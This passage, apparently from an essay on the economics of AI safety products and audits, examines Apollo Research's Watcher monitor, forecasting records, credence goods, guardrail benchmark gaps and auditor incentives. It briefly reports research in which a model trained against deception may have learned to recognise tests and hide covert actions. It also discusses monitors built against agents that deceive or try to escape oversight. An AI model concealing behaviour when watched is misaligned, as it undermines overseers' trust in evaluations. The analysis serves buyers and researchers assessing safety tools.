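As part of the conversion, Apollo Research also set up a separate team to build products, starting with the monitor that became Watcher. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher's two parts. Watcher Live blocks or redirects a coding agent as it works, and Watcher Analyze searches past runs for failures. Researchers design new monitors, the product team deploys them at customers' companies, and what goes wrong there guides the next round of research. In a later recruitment post, Apollo Research said that many organisations had deployed Watcher and that it was one of the few security products that address deception and attempts to escape oversight. The company was thus selling protection against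 a danger it had been warning about since 2023. Hobbhahn testified about the same danger before the US Senate in September 2026.

Nothing in this history shows that Apollo issued the warning to sell the product. The warning came more than two years before Watcher, and Apollo disclosed from the start that it might charge for its work. But each stage made the next one easier to finance. The early warning attracted donors, their money paid for the tests, and the results gave investors and customers a reason to believe in the company.

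### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts

Apollo also benefits from the reputation of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. He was one of Apollo's three official advisers by April 2024 and is its first mission director, a board member who may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. His fame comes mainly from two forecasts. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021, described the next five years of AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI begins to automate its own development and becomes superhuman within about three years.

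Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed the 2021 forecast and found that most of its technical predictions proved correct, while most of its political and cultural ones did not. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table gives some of the results, along with a later forecast from Kokotajlo's model.

| Date of forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
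|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents | Correct |
| 2021 | AI companies earn enough by 2023 to recover the cost of $100 million training runs | Correct |
| 2021 | A great surge of AI propaganda | Smaller than he expected |
| 2021 | The internet splits into separate ideological networks | Did not happen |
| April 2025 | A score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
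| April 2025 | The leading developer's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| April 2025 | China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026 | Leading Chinese developers still compete |
| August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance that AI is speeding up AI progress at least 1.7 times by November | METR's estimate for Anthropic implies about 1.7 times |

Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress overall had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, after more data came in. But by November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, had used METR's estimate to calculate that AI's acceleration of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

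Kokotajlo's expected dates have also moved. When *AI 2027* came out, he and his co-authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the big breakthrough, but their even-odds date, by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, was somewhat later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's even-odds date for AI that could replace a developer's software engineers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he had brought it forward to mid-2028 by April. In November he and his colleagues all predicted that AI able to replace a developer's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but frequent revision makes it easier to remember only the date that turns out to be right.

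This is a strong technical record, but its many predictions are not independent. Nardo attributes much of the success of forecasters like Kokotajlo to taking steady trends on a graph seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. Predictions that depend on the same trend tend to come true together, so ten of them are weaker evidence of skill than ten independent ones.

His record also shows that forecasting skill can be narrow. In one essay, written over a single weekend, he foresaw agents but misjudged propaganda. His forecasts aren't evidence of whether Watcher catches a deceptive agent, although a customer who sees his name on Apollo's board may trust the product more.

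### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, turned his forecasts into money by investing. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then founded an investment fund with the same name, which bets on companies that should gain if he is right. It soon managed more than a billion dollars. We don't yet know whether his forecast is right, but it roughly agrees with Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027.

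His investors can see regularly whether his forecasts are making them money. Watcher's customers can't judge its monitor as easily, because a year without a disaster could mean that the monitor worked or that there was nothing to catch. The fund also has a different bias. It gains when AI advances and its holdings become more valuable, whereas a safety-tools company gains when people worry about AI. A fund's results can also mislead, because high returns during a long boom in AI shares may amount to one big correct bet. Managers also usually collect part of their fees even when they are wrong.

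### How much one correct call proves

Suppose 1,000 people each predict one surprising event. Of these, 990 are guessing and have a 2% chance of being right, while 10 are skilled and have a 50% chance. On average, about 20 guessers and 5 skilled forecasters will be right. Although a skilled forecaster is 25 times as likely to be right as a guesser, guessers outnumber skilled forecasters 99 to 1, so only about one in five correct predictions comes from a skilled forecaster.

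A correct prediction is still useful evidence because it raises the chance that a person is skilled from 1% to about 20%. If everyone made a second, unrelated prediction, 86% of those who got both right would be skilled.

That calculation fails if people make many predictions and the public hears only about the correct ones. Suppose each of the 1,000 makes 20 predictions. About 329 guessers will get at least one right, as will all 10 skilled forecasters, so someone with at least one correct prediction has only a 3% chance of being skilled. Even among people with two or more, only about one in seven will be skilled. A buyer who doesn't know how many predictions a company has made can't tell how much its famous one shows about its skill.

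The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for predicting the housing crash that led to the financial crisis of 2008. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his later predictions. In January 2009 Roubini said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115.

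Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) tested whether this pattern was common. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, they combined a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. Every six months, the newspaper asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. They compared how often each economist correctly predicted extreme outcomes with how accurate that economist was overall.

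Forecasters who were better at calling extreme outcomes were worse in general. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record in the survey, missing by 41.5% compared with an average of 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Sung Won Sohn, who came first in the survey for 2005, had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds. He had raised his forecasts after visiting a company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough, and concluded that people must have money to spend.

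Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and an economist has private evidence that points to 6%. If the evidence is as reliable as the general expectation, the best forecast is 4%, halfway between them. A careful economist will forecast 4%, and one who overreacts to the evidence will forecast 6%. In the rare year when inflation reaches 6%, the economist who overreacted is exactly right and the careful one is off by two points. In most other years, the careful economist will be closer.

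A critic on the blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data was very little and that the result was almost automatic, because people who make many extreme forecasts will both correctly predict more extreme outcomes and make larger errors. That is true, but it is also Denrell and Fang's explanation for why a famous correct forecast is misleading. The critic reports a correlation of 0.53 between the measure of extreme calls and the average error. This accounts for only about 28% of the variation in error, so some bold economists must have been quite accurate.

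Bold forecasts also do better when the consensus is wrong, as it has been about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, although they had products to sell. A buyer who had followed Denrell's advice to trust moderate forecasters would have been badly prepared for 2026.

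### Why forecasters exaggerate

Forecasters may make extreme predictions on purpose. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied what happens when forecasters care about prizes or reputation as well as accuracy. Suppose only the best forecast wins a prize, and an economist has private evidence of 6% inflation but an overall best estimate of 4%. A forecast of 4% is more likely to be right, but if she predicts 5% and inflation turns out that high, she will share the prize with fewer rivals. Forecasters in such a contest therefore put more weight on their private evidence than they would in an honest forecast.

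A forecaster who wants to look well informed can face the opposite temptation. Suppose customers believe that the economist reports honestly. They will infer the economist's evidence from the forecast, and later judge that evidence by how close it came to the truth. The economist's best guess at the truth is 4%, so the economist would expect to look best informed if customers inferred evidence pointing to 4%. An honest person with that evidence would have forecast 3%, so the economist says 3%. Customers who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts then become less precise but not biased in either direction.

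The cited studies found that professional forecasts tend to be too extreme, as one would expect in a contest. Warnings about AI probably also resemble a contest, at least for a new company. Few people remember the fourth organisation to warn about scheming, and an unknown start-up loses little by being wrong. An established company with large clients has more to lose from an embarrassing false alarm, and may prefer to keep its warnings close to other experts' views.

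### Scoring every forecast

The obvious remedy is to count misses as well as hits. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed how much this matters in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best use of the available information and had an average error of 0.64. Another had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast, and had an average error of 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, however, the exaggerator did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Predicting catastrophe every time therefore becomes a good strategy if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe.

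The Brier score is a common way to score a full record of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one of ten possible dangers turns out to be real. A company that gave each danger a 90% chance scores 0.73, while one that gave each a 10% chance scores 0.09. The first company can still advertise that it was 90% sure of the danger that appeared. Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating, because the best expected score comes from stating the probability they believe.

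Scoring every prediction can also reveal skill, which a few famous correct predictions can't. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament that scored forecasters on probabilities they updated daily. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, found that its accuracy came partly from recruiting and keeping better forecasters. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the team's best method of combining their predictions was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

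Some of a safety company's warnings are hard to score. No company can build up a record of predicting human extinction, and if a warning prevents the harm it describes, it will look like a false alarm. Companies can still forecast smaller events that will settle within months, such as how often the next model will deceive its user in a particular test. If they publish the probabilities in advance and keep the failed forecasts public, buyers can see those failures as well as the successes that made the company famous.

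### Foreseeing a risk and fixing it

Even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't show that a company's product works. An epidemiologist who correctly predicts a pandemic may not know how to make a vaccine. Denrell sees companies make the same mistake of taking success in one area as proof of skill in another when they pay fortunes to executives who had one great success in a different industry.

A company can predict a problem correctly and still be unable to fix it fully. Apollo had foreseen deception by AI models and spent two years studying it, but its study with OpenAI produced only a partial remedy. The teams trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before it acted, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real, because the training also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, and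 it may have learned partly to hide its behaviour. In a separate OpenAI test based on conversations like those of ordinary users, which measured deception differently, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

Some of the skill carries over. A monitor has to recognise deception, and people who have spent years designing tests for it know better than most what it looks like. That makes Apollo a more promising supplier than a company new to the subject. But only tests of Watcher itself can show what share of dangerous actions it will catch and how often it will interrupt harmless work.

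## Can a buyer tell whether a safety tool works?

Most businesses that buy a monitor for their AI agents can't test it thoroughly, and they may learn little about how well it works even after using it for a year. Economists call this kind of product a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge how good it is, or whether they needed it, even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts credence goods with clothes, which customers can inspect before they buy, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it.

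Customers can judge some features of a safety tool from experience. They will notice within a week if it slows their programmers down. But they may never find out whether their agents would have done anything dangerous without it.

### Three ways to exploit a buyer

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how an expert can exploit a customer who knows less. The expert can sell more than the customer needs (overtreatment), deliver less than they need (undertreatment) or charge for work nobody did (overcharging). The table illustrates each with a leaking car cooler, an example from *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), and with invented cases in AI safety.

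| | The mechanic | The safety company |
|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment | Replaces the cooler when a new gasket would stop the leak | Sells round-the-clock monitoring for agents that can't reach any sensitive data |
| Undertreatment | Fits a gasket when the cooler itself is broken | Runs a short standard test on a model that needs weeks of expert attention |
| Overcharging | Fits a gasket and bills for a cooler | Bills for 200 hours of expert red-teaming and runs an automated program overnight |

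How a seller can cheat depends on what the customer can check. If drivers pay only when the car runs again, a mechanic can't profit from doing too little, but he can make a small repair and bill for a large one. If they ask to keep the old parts, he can't bill for parts he didn't replace, so he may replace parts that were fine. Like the old parts, a monitor's logs can prove that the monitor ran, but not that the company needed it.

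In every earlier economic model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed, customers could verify either the work or the result. Buyers of protection against rare AI harms may be unable to verify the result for years, and they often can't verify the work either, so they are probably easier to exploit than the customers in those models.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up in the neighbouring trade of security compliance, of fabricating evidence that its customers met security standards and of sending them to audit firms that approved the reports without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the customers who relied on them may be liable. Delve disputes the accusation and says its reports looked alike because they used standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.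 The claims are unproven, but after they appeared several customers announced that they were switching to competitors. If the accusation is true, these customers had paid for checks that nobody made and learned this only from a whistleblower.

### When the company that finds the danger sells the remedy

Experts who also sell the treatment earn more when they diagnose a bigger problem. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) measured how often this leads to unnecessary work by sending one patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth. Under Swiss guidelines the tooth should not be filled, and four dentists who helped the researchers agreed. All 180 dentists examined him and saw the same X-ray.

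Fifty of them (28%) recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average price of 535 Swiss francs. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

Some of these dentists may have made honest mistakes, which would help explain why they disagreed so much about which teeth to fill. But dentists with free time recommended more unnecessary work. Each extra day patients had to wait for an appointment lowered the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by more than a percentage point. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that dentists recommended the work to fill idle hours, although bad dentists may also have shorter waiting lists. Competition, measured by the number of dentists nearby, made no significant difference, and neither did the patient saying he was also getting an opinion online.

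In the experiment, 72% of the dentists turned down easy money, which also counts in favour of expert sellers. Studies of Chinese doctors give clearer evidence that money affects advice. In *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2012) concluded that financial incentives largely explained why doctors prescribed too many antibiotics. Gottschalk and colleagues summarise another Chinese experiment, in which doctors prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients only when the doctors would receive a share of the price.

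Apollo Research is in a similar position to the dentists, because it warns businesses about deceptive agents and sells them Watcher. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a customer needed Watcher than whether a tooth needed a filling. Dentists have guidelines for fillings, but there is much less agreement about which companies need to monitor their coding agents. If researchers sent the same company to 180 safety vendors, they would struggle to tell which ones had recommended too much.

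Customers who misunderstand their problem may fare worst. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which researchers posing as customers took computers to German repair shops. Those who suggested a wrong cause for the fault faced prices about twice as high as those who suggested nothing, and suggesting the right cause saved no money. Public warnings about AI can lead a manager to suspect the wrong cause. After reading about scheming, a manager may ask for protection against it when the company's real problem is that its agents can access too many files.

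### What a clean record proves

Suppose one in every 1,000 deployments of an AI agent leads to a serious incident, and a customer buys a safety tool that does nothing to change this. The chance of getting through 300 deployments without a serious incident is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%. About three in four customers with 300 deployments each would therefore have no serious incidents while using a worthless tool.

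An excellent tool that prevented 90% of incidents would produce a perfect record 97% of the time. The two tools usually produce the same record, so a customer learns little from a perfect one. A customer who initially thought the two tools equally likely should put the chance of having the excellent one at only 57% after 300 clean deployments.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if no incidents occur in n trials, the true rate is probably below 3/n. If the rate is p, the chance of n trials without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n and lower when p is higher. So 300 deployments without an incident show only that the rate is probably below 1%, which is ten times the rate in the example. To show that it is probably below one in 1,000, the customer would need about 3,000.

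The seller can find out much sooner than any one customer whether its tool works. If 100 customers each make 300 deployments, the worthless tool will let through about 30 incidents in total and the excellent one about three. Buyers could then tell the two tools apart, but only if customers report their incidents and the seller publishes the total. A seller with a bad tool won't want to publish it, and customers may prefer not to disclose their incidents.

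### When nothing happens

Thousands of deployments without an incident don't prove that a safety tool worked, because the danger may have been small anyway. A tool that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed, a problem known as the prevention paradox. For example, programmers spent years correcting dates in old software before 1 January 2000. Little went wrong on the day, and people still argue about whether the work was necessary.

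Sellers of good and bad safety tools can therefore make the same claims to customers. If nothing goes wrong, both can say that their tool prevented an incident. If something does go wrong, both can say that it would have been worse without the tool, or that the customer should have bought the more expensive version. This also hurts honest sellers, because a customer who has had three years without an incident may cancel a monitor that was preventing disasters.

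Sellers can also point to the number of actions their tools have blocked, but most of those actions may have been harmless. A monitor might catch 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it will raise almost 21,000 alarms per million actions, and only 900 of them will be real. A customer who sees that many alarms may conclude that the agents are far more dangerous than they are.

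In principle, a buyer could solve this problem by comparing similar agents with and without the tool. With 10,000 deployments in each group, the customer in the earlier example would expect about ten incidents without the excellent tool and one with it. Few businesses make that many deployments, and fewer would leave half of them unprotected for an experiment.

### Advertised and measured performance

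Buyers who can't learn from experience have to rely on test results, and the seller often chooses the test. Few direct comparisons exist between what AI safety companies advertise and what independent testers measure. One of the clearest involves a related product, a detector of AI-written text. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company Workado had advertised its detector as 98% accurate, while independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing. According to the complaint, Workado had trained the model behind it to classify only academic writing. The company settled, and the agency's final order bars it from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

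A product's accuracy on one kind of material is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails, programs that block harmful requests before they reach an AI model, from developers such as Meta, Google and IBM. He used 1,445 requests, some from published collections and some that he wrote for the study. The guardrail with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the published requests but only 33.8% of the new ones. One of IBM's guardrails had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

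Developers may have trained their guardrails on the published requests, which would make those scores useless as a guide to real attacks. The new requests may also have been harder, and there were only 145 of them. Young didn't compare his results with the figures the developers advertise. Still, a buyer who chose a guardrail by its scores on the published requests could have badly overestimated its protection.

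A single accuracy figure can hide how often a guardrail misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. The lowest-scoring guardrail in Young's test was right 38.0% of the time, hardly better than the 35% it would have scored by letting every request through. If one request in 1,000 in real traffic is harmful, a guardrail that never blocks anything would be 99.9% accurate. Buyers should therefore ask what share of harmful requests a product catches and what share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

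Work from 2026 gives further reasons to doubt that test results carry over to real use. *CorrectGuard* (2026) notes that guardrails' performance can vary substantially with the type of attack and the application. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) found that, in a simulated market where AI agents traded with one another, a strong result for a guardrail depended largely on the software around the agents.

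A benchmark, or standard test, can also measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, combined each model's results on tests of general ability into one score, then checked how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on many safety benchmarks followed it closely, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, which the researchers called safetywashing. Results on other safety benchmarks did not follow general ability.

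Safety tools that use a language model to spot danger raise the same difficulty. A monitor may score higher this year only because its maker switched to a newer model. The customer still gets better protection, but perhaps any competitor that made the switch could have provided the same improvement. The higher score therefore gives the customer no reason to pay extra for the seller's expertise in safety.

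### What helps a buyer

Test results are more trustworthy when the tester fixes the rules in advance, because nobody can then discard the tests that went badly. For example, the testing company SecureIQLab published its plan for testing AI security products, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), in March, before testing was due to begin in April. It followed a standard for tests of anti-malware software. According to SecureIQLab, the plan covers 32 scenarios and nobody commissioned it. However, publishing the scenarios lets vendors prepare for them. Young's results suggest that testers should publish the rules but keep the test requests secret.

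Testers can have conflicts of interest too. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that the testing company NSS Labs published a guardrail-testing framework with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. All three sell the kind of technology such tests would cover, so a buyer should find out what the support involved. NSS Labs also argues that many businesses' AI systems fail basic tests, a warning that could bring it customers.

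Because real incidents are scarce, buyers can test a monitor by planting faults. A company can insert 100 dangerous actions into its agents' records, without telling the seller which they are, and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 100, the rule of thumb implies that it probably misses fewer than 3% of similar actions. The company should also include plenty of harmless actions, because a monitor that flags everything would also catch all 100. The main weakness of this test is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. The actions of an AI agent trying to avoid detection would probably be harder to catch than faults an employee made up quickly.

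A tool can also do well alone and add little to the protection that a company already has. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, studied what happens when an AI system and its AI auditor have the same blind spots, perhaps because both use the same underlying model. If each misses a share p of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, together they miss:

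p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose an agent's built-in checks and a new monitor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 this rises to 12%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 20%, so the monitor adds nothing. In one scenario, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that an internal audit would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions they chose, including a very high overlap between the auditor's blind spots and the agent's. Buyers still have good reason to ask which model a monitor uses, and to test it by planting faults that their existing checks are known to miss.

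Warranties give the seller a reason to care whether the tool works. Dulleck and colleagues tested a similar idea in a laboratory market. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review, making sellers liable for solving the customer's problem improved the market considerably, but letting customers verify which service they had received made little difference.

The sellers of the two tools in the earlier example could each promise a customer $1 million for every serious incident. If the customer makes 300 deployments a year, the seller of the worthless tool would pay $300,000 a year on average, and the seller of the excellent one $30,000, so the good seller can offer the warranty for much less. Rare harms weaken this remedy too. The bad seller still has a 74% chance of paying nothing in the first year, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays for a large incident. A warranty is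 more credible if an insurer backs it with its own capital.

A buyer can also ask one company whether it needs a tool and buy the tool from another. Darby and Karni discussed this approach in 1973. The evidence on whether it helps is mixed. In a 2017 laboratory experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, participants played doctors who either treated the patients they had diagnosed or left the treatment to someone else. Separating the two jobs reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain was not statistically significant.

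Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis suggests that separating diagnosis from treatment works best when the two have little in common, as when doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them. It works less well for car repairs, because a mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault has already done much of the repair. Monitoring AI agents is probably closer to car repair. An adviser has to study the permissions and past behaviour of a company's agents to find out how they might cause harm, and the maker of a monitor would have to learn much of this again. An independent adviser therefore makes most sense for the simpler question of whether the company needs a monitor at all.

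## Does an auditor go easier on the developer that pays it?

A business that can't test an AI model itself may rely on an outside auditor's report. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most outside audits of algorithms, the company being audited pays the auditor. If the company also chooses the auditor, this is called an auditee-pays model. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers against safety standards. Developers would typically select and pay their IVOs under both the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, and a pilot scheme that Connecticut has already enacted.

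AI auditing is too new for its data to show whether auditors are more lenient when the developer pays them, so most of the evidence is about pollution inspectors, credit rating agencies and accountants.

### The price of candour

Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw in a developer's safeguards. If it reports the flaw plainly, the developer may hire someone else next year. If it plays the flaw down, outsiders may find out and stop trusting its reports. For an auditor that cares only about money, candour pays only if:

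chance of exposure × loss of reputation > chance of losing the client × client's future profit

The loss of reputation is the profit the auditor would lose if outsiders caught it softening a report. The chance of losing the client includes only the risk added by a candid report, since clients also leave for other reasons.

Brundage and colleagues estimate prices for frontier audits but describe the estimates as very uncertain. A limited audit, lasting a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A moderate audit, which takes months and draws on internal documents and staff interviews, might cost $1 million or more. The other numbers in this example are invented.

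Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year for a moderate audit, and the auditor keeps 20% of that as profit. Over five years, the auditor earns $1 million in profit from the client. If a candid report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, candour is more profitable only if the auditor's reputation is worth more than $10 million ($500,000 ÷ 0.05). For a yearly limited audit at the same margin, that threshold is $3 million to $6 million.

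Now suppose the auditor also sells the developer $3 million of safety tools a year at a 40% margin. The tools add $6 million of profit over five years, making the client worth $7 million. If the developer would cancel both contracts after a bad report, reporting honestly costs the auditor $3.5 million on average, so its reputation must be worth more than $70 million to outweigh the temptation to soften the report. An auditor that sold only audits would need a reputation worth $10 million. Selling both to the same client therefore creates a stronger temptation than selling audits alone, and a company that sold only tools would have no report to soften.

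These results depend heavily on the chance of exposure. If it were 25% instead of 5%, the two figures would fall to $2 million and $14 million.

The inequality also leaves out conscience and the law. Many auditors would report a danger no matter how much business they lost, and an auditor that hides one may be sued. Unconscious bias may still make auditors more lenient, and only evidence can show the net effect of these influences.

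### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors already had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

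The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, followed new audit rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

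The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it would usually have cost to take and analyse the required samples, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them all.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in their smoke), but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

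| Who chose and paid the auditor | In auditors' reports | In the engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors working under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

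In Gujarat, at least, better incentives made the same auditors much more truthful, even though some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial however hard they try. The improvement didn't come from hiring better people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to meet the limit under the new rules.

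We can't tell from the trial how much of this was due to changing who paid. The researchers tested the new rules as a package, which also nearly doubled the average fee and added surprise checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably helped. But the researchers hadn't assigned the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the jump.

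Gujarat was also an extreme case. Before the trial, auditors, plants and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200. Frontier AI evaluators have better-known reputations to protect, so there is no reason to expect false reports on the same scale. But when Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors, licensing, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence did not keep the auditors honest.

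### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying.

Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings the two agencies gave the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain the change, because Moody's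 rated the same bonds throughout.

The average increase was only about 20% of a rating category, but Jiang and colleagues calculated that it saved a typical issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, or where the issuer had more at stake. If S&P had simply decided that it had been too strict, its ratings should have risen for other bonds too.

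Higher ratings can still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, the agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors, and gave earlier warning. Its explanation is that a contract with the issuer helps an agency get private information. If that's right, the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found were at least partly justified by what the agencies had learned.

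One serious argument for letting AI developers pay their auditors is that it may give the auditors better access. An auditor needs the developer's help to read internal documents and interview staff, and a developer may cooperate more with a firm it has chosen. Without useful information, an independent auditor is no better than a biased one with full access. But a developer could give the same access to an auditor whom someone else pays.

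Changing who pays can also create a new conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit when a risky, high-yielding bond gets a high rating. A hospital that had already bought an AI model might similarly prefer an auditor who said the model was safe.

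### What happens when a competitor arrives

Competition could make auditors more honest, because customers could abandon one that misled them, or more lenient, because a client that disliked a report could go elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of a third rating agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how S&P and Moody's behaved as competition increased.

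The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself at different times, the proportion fell to about one in nine.

The ratings also became less informative. In one comparison, where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

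Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that defaults there were not harder to predict. They concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that a good reputation brings, giving agencies less reason to protect their reputations. This corresponds to a smaller loss of reputation in the inequality.

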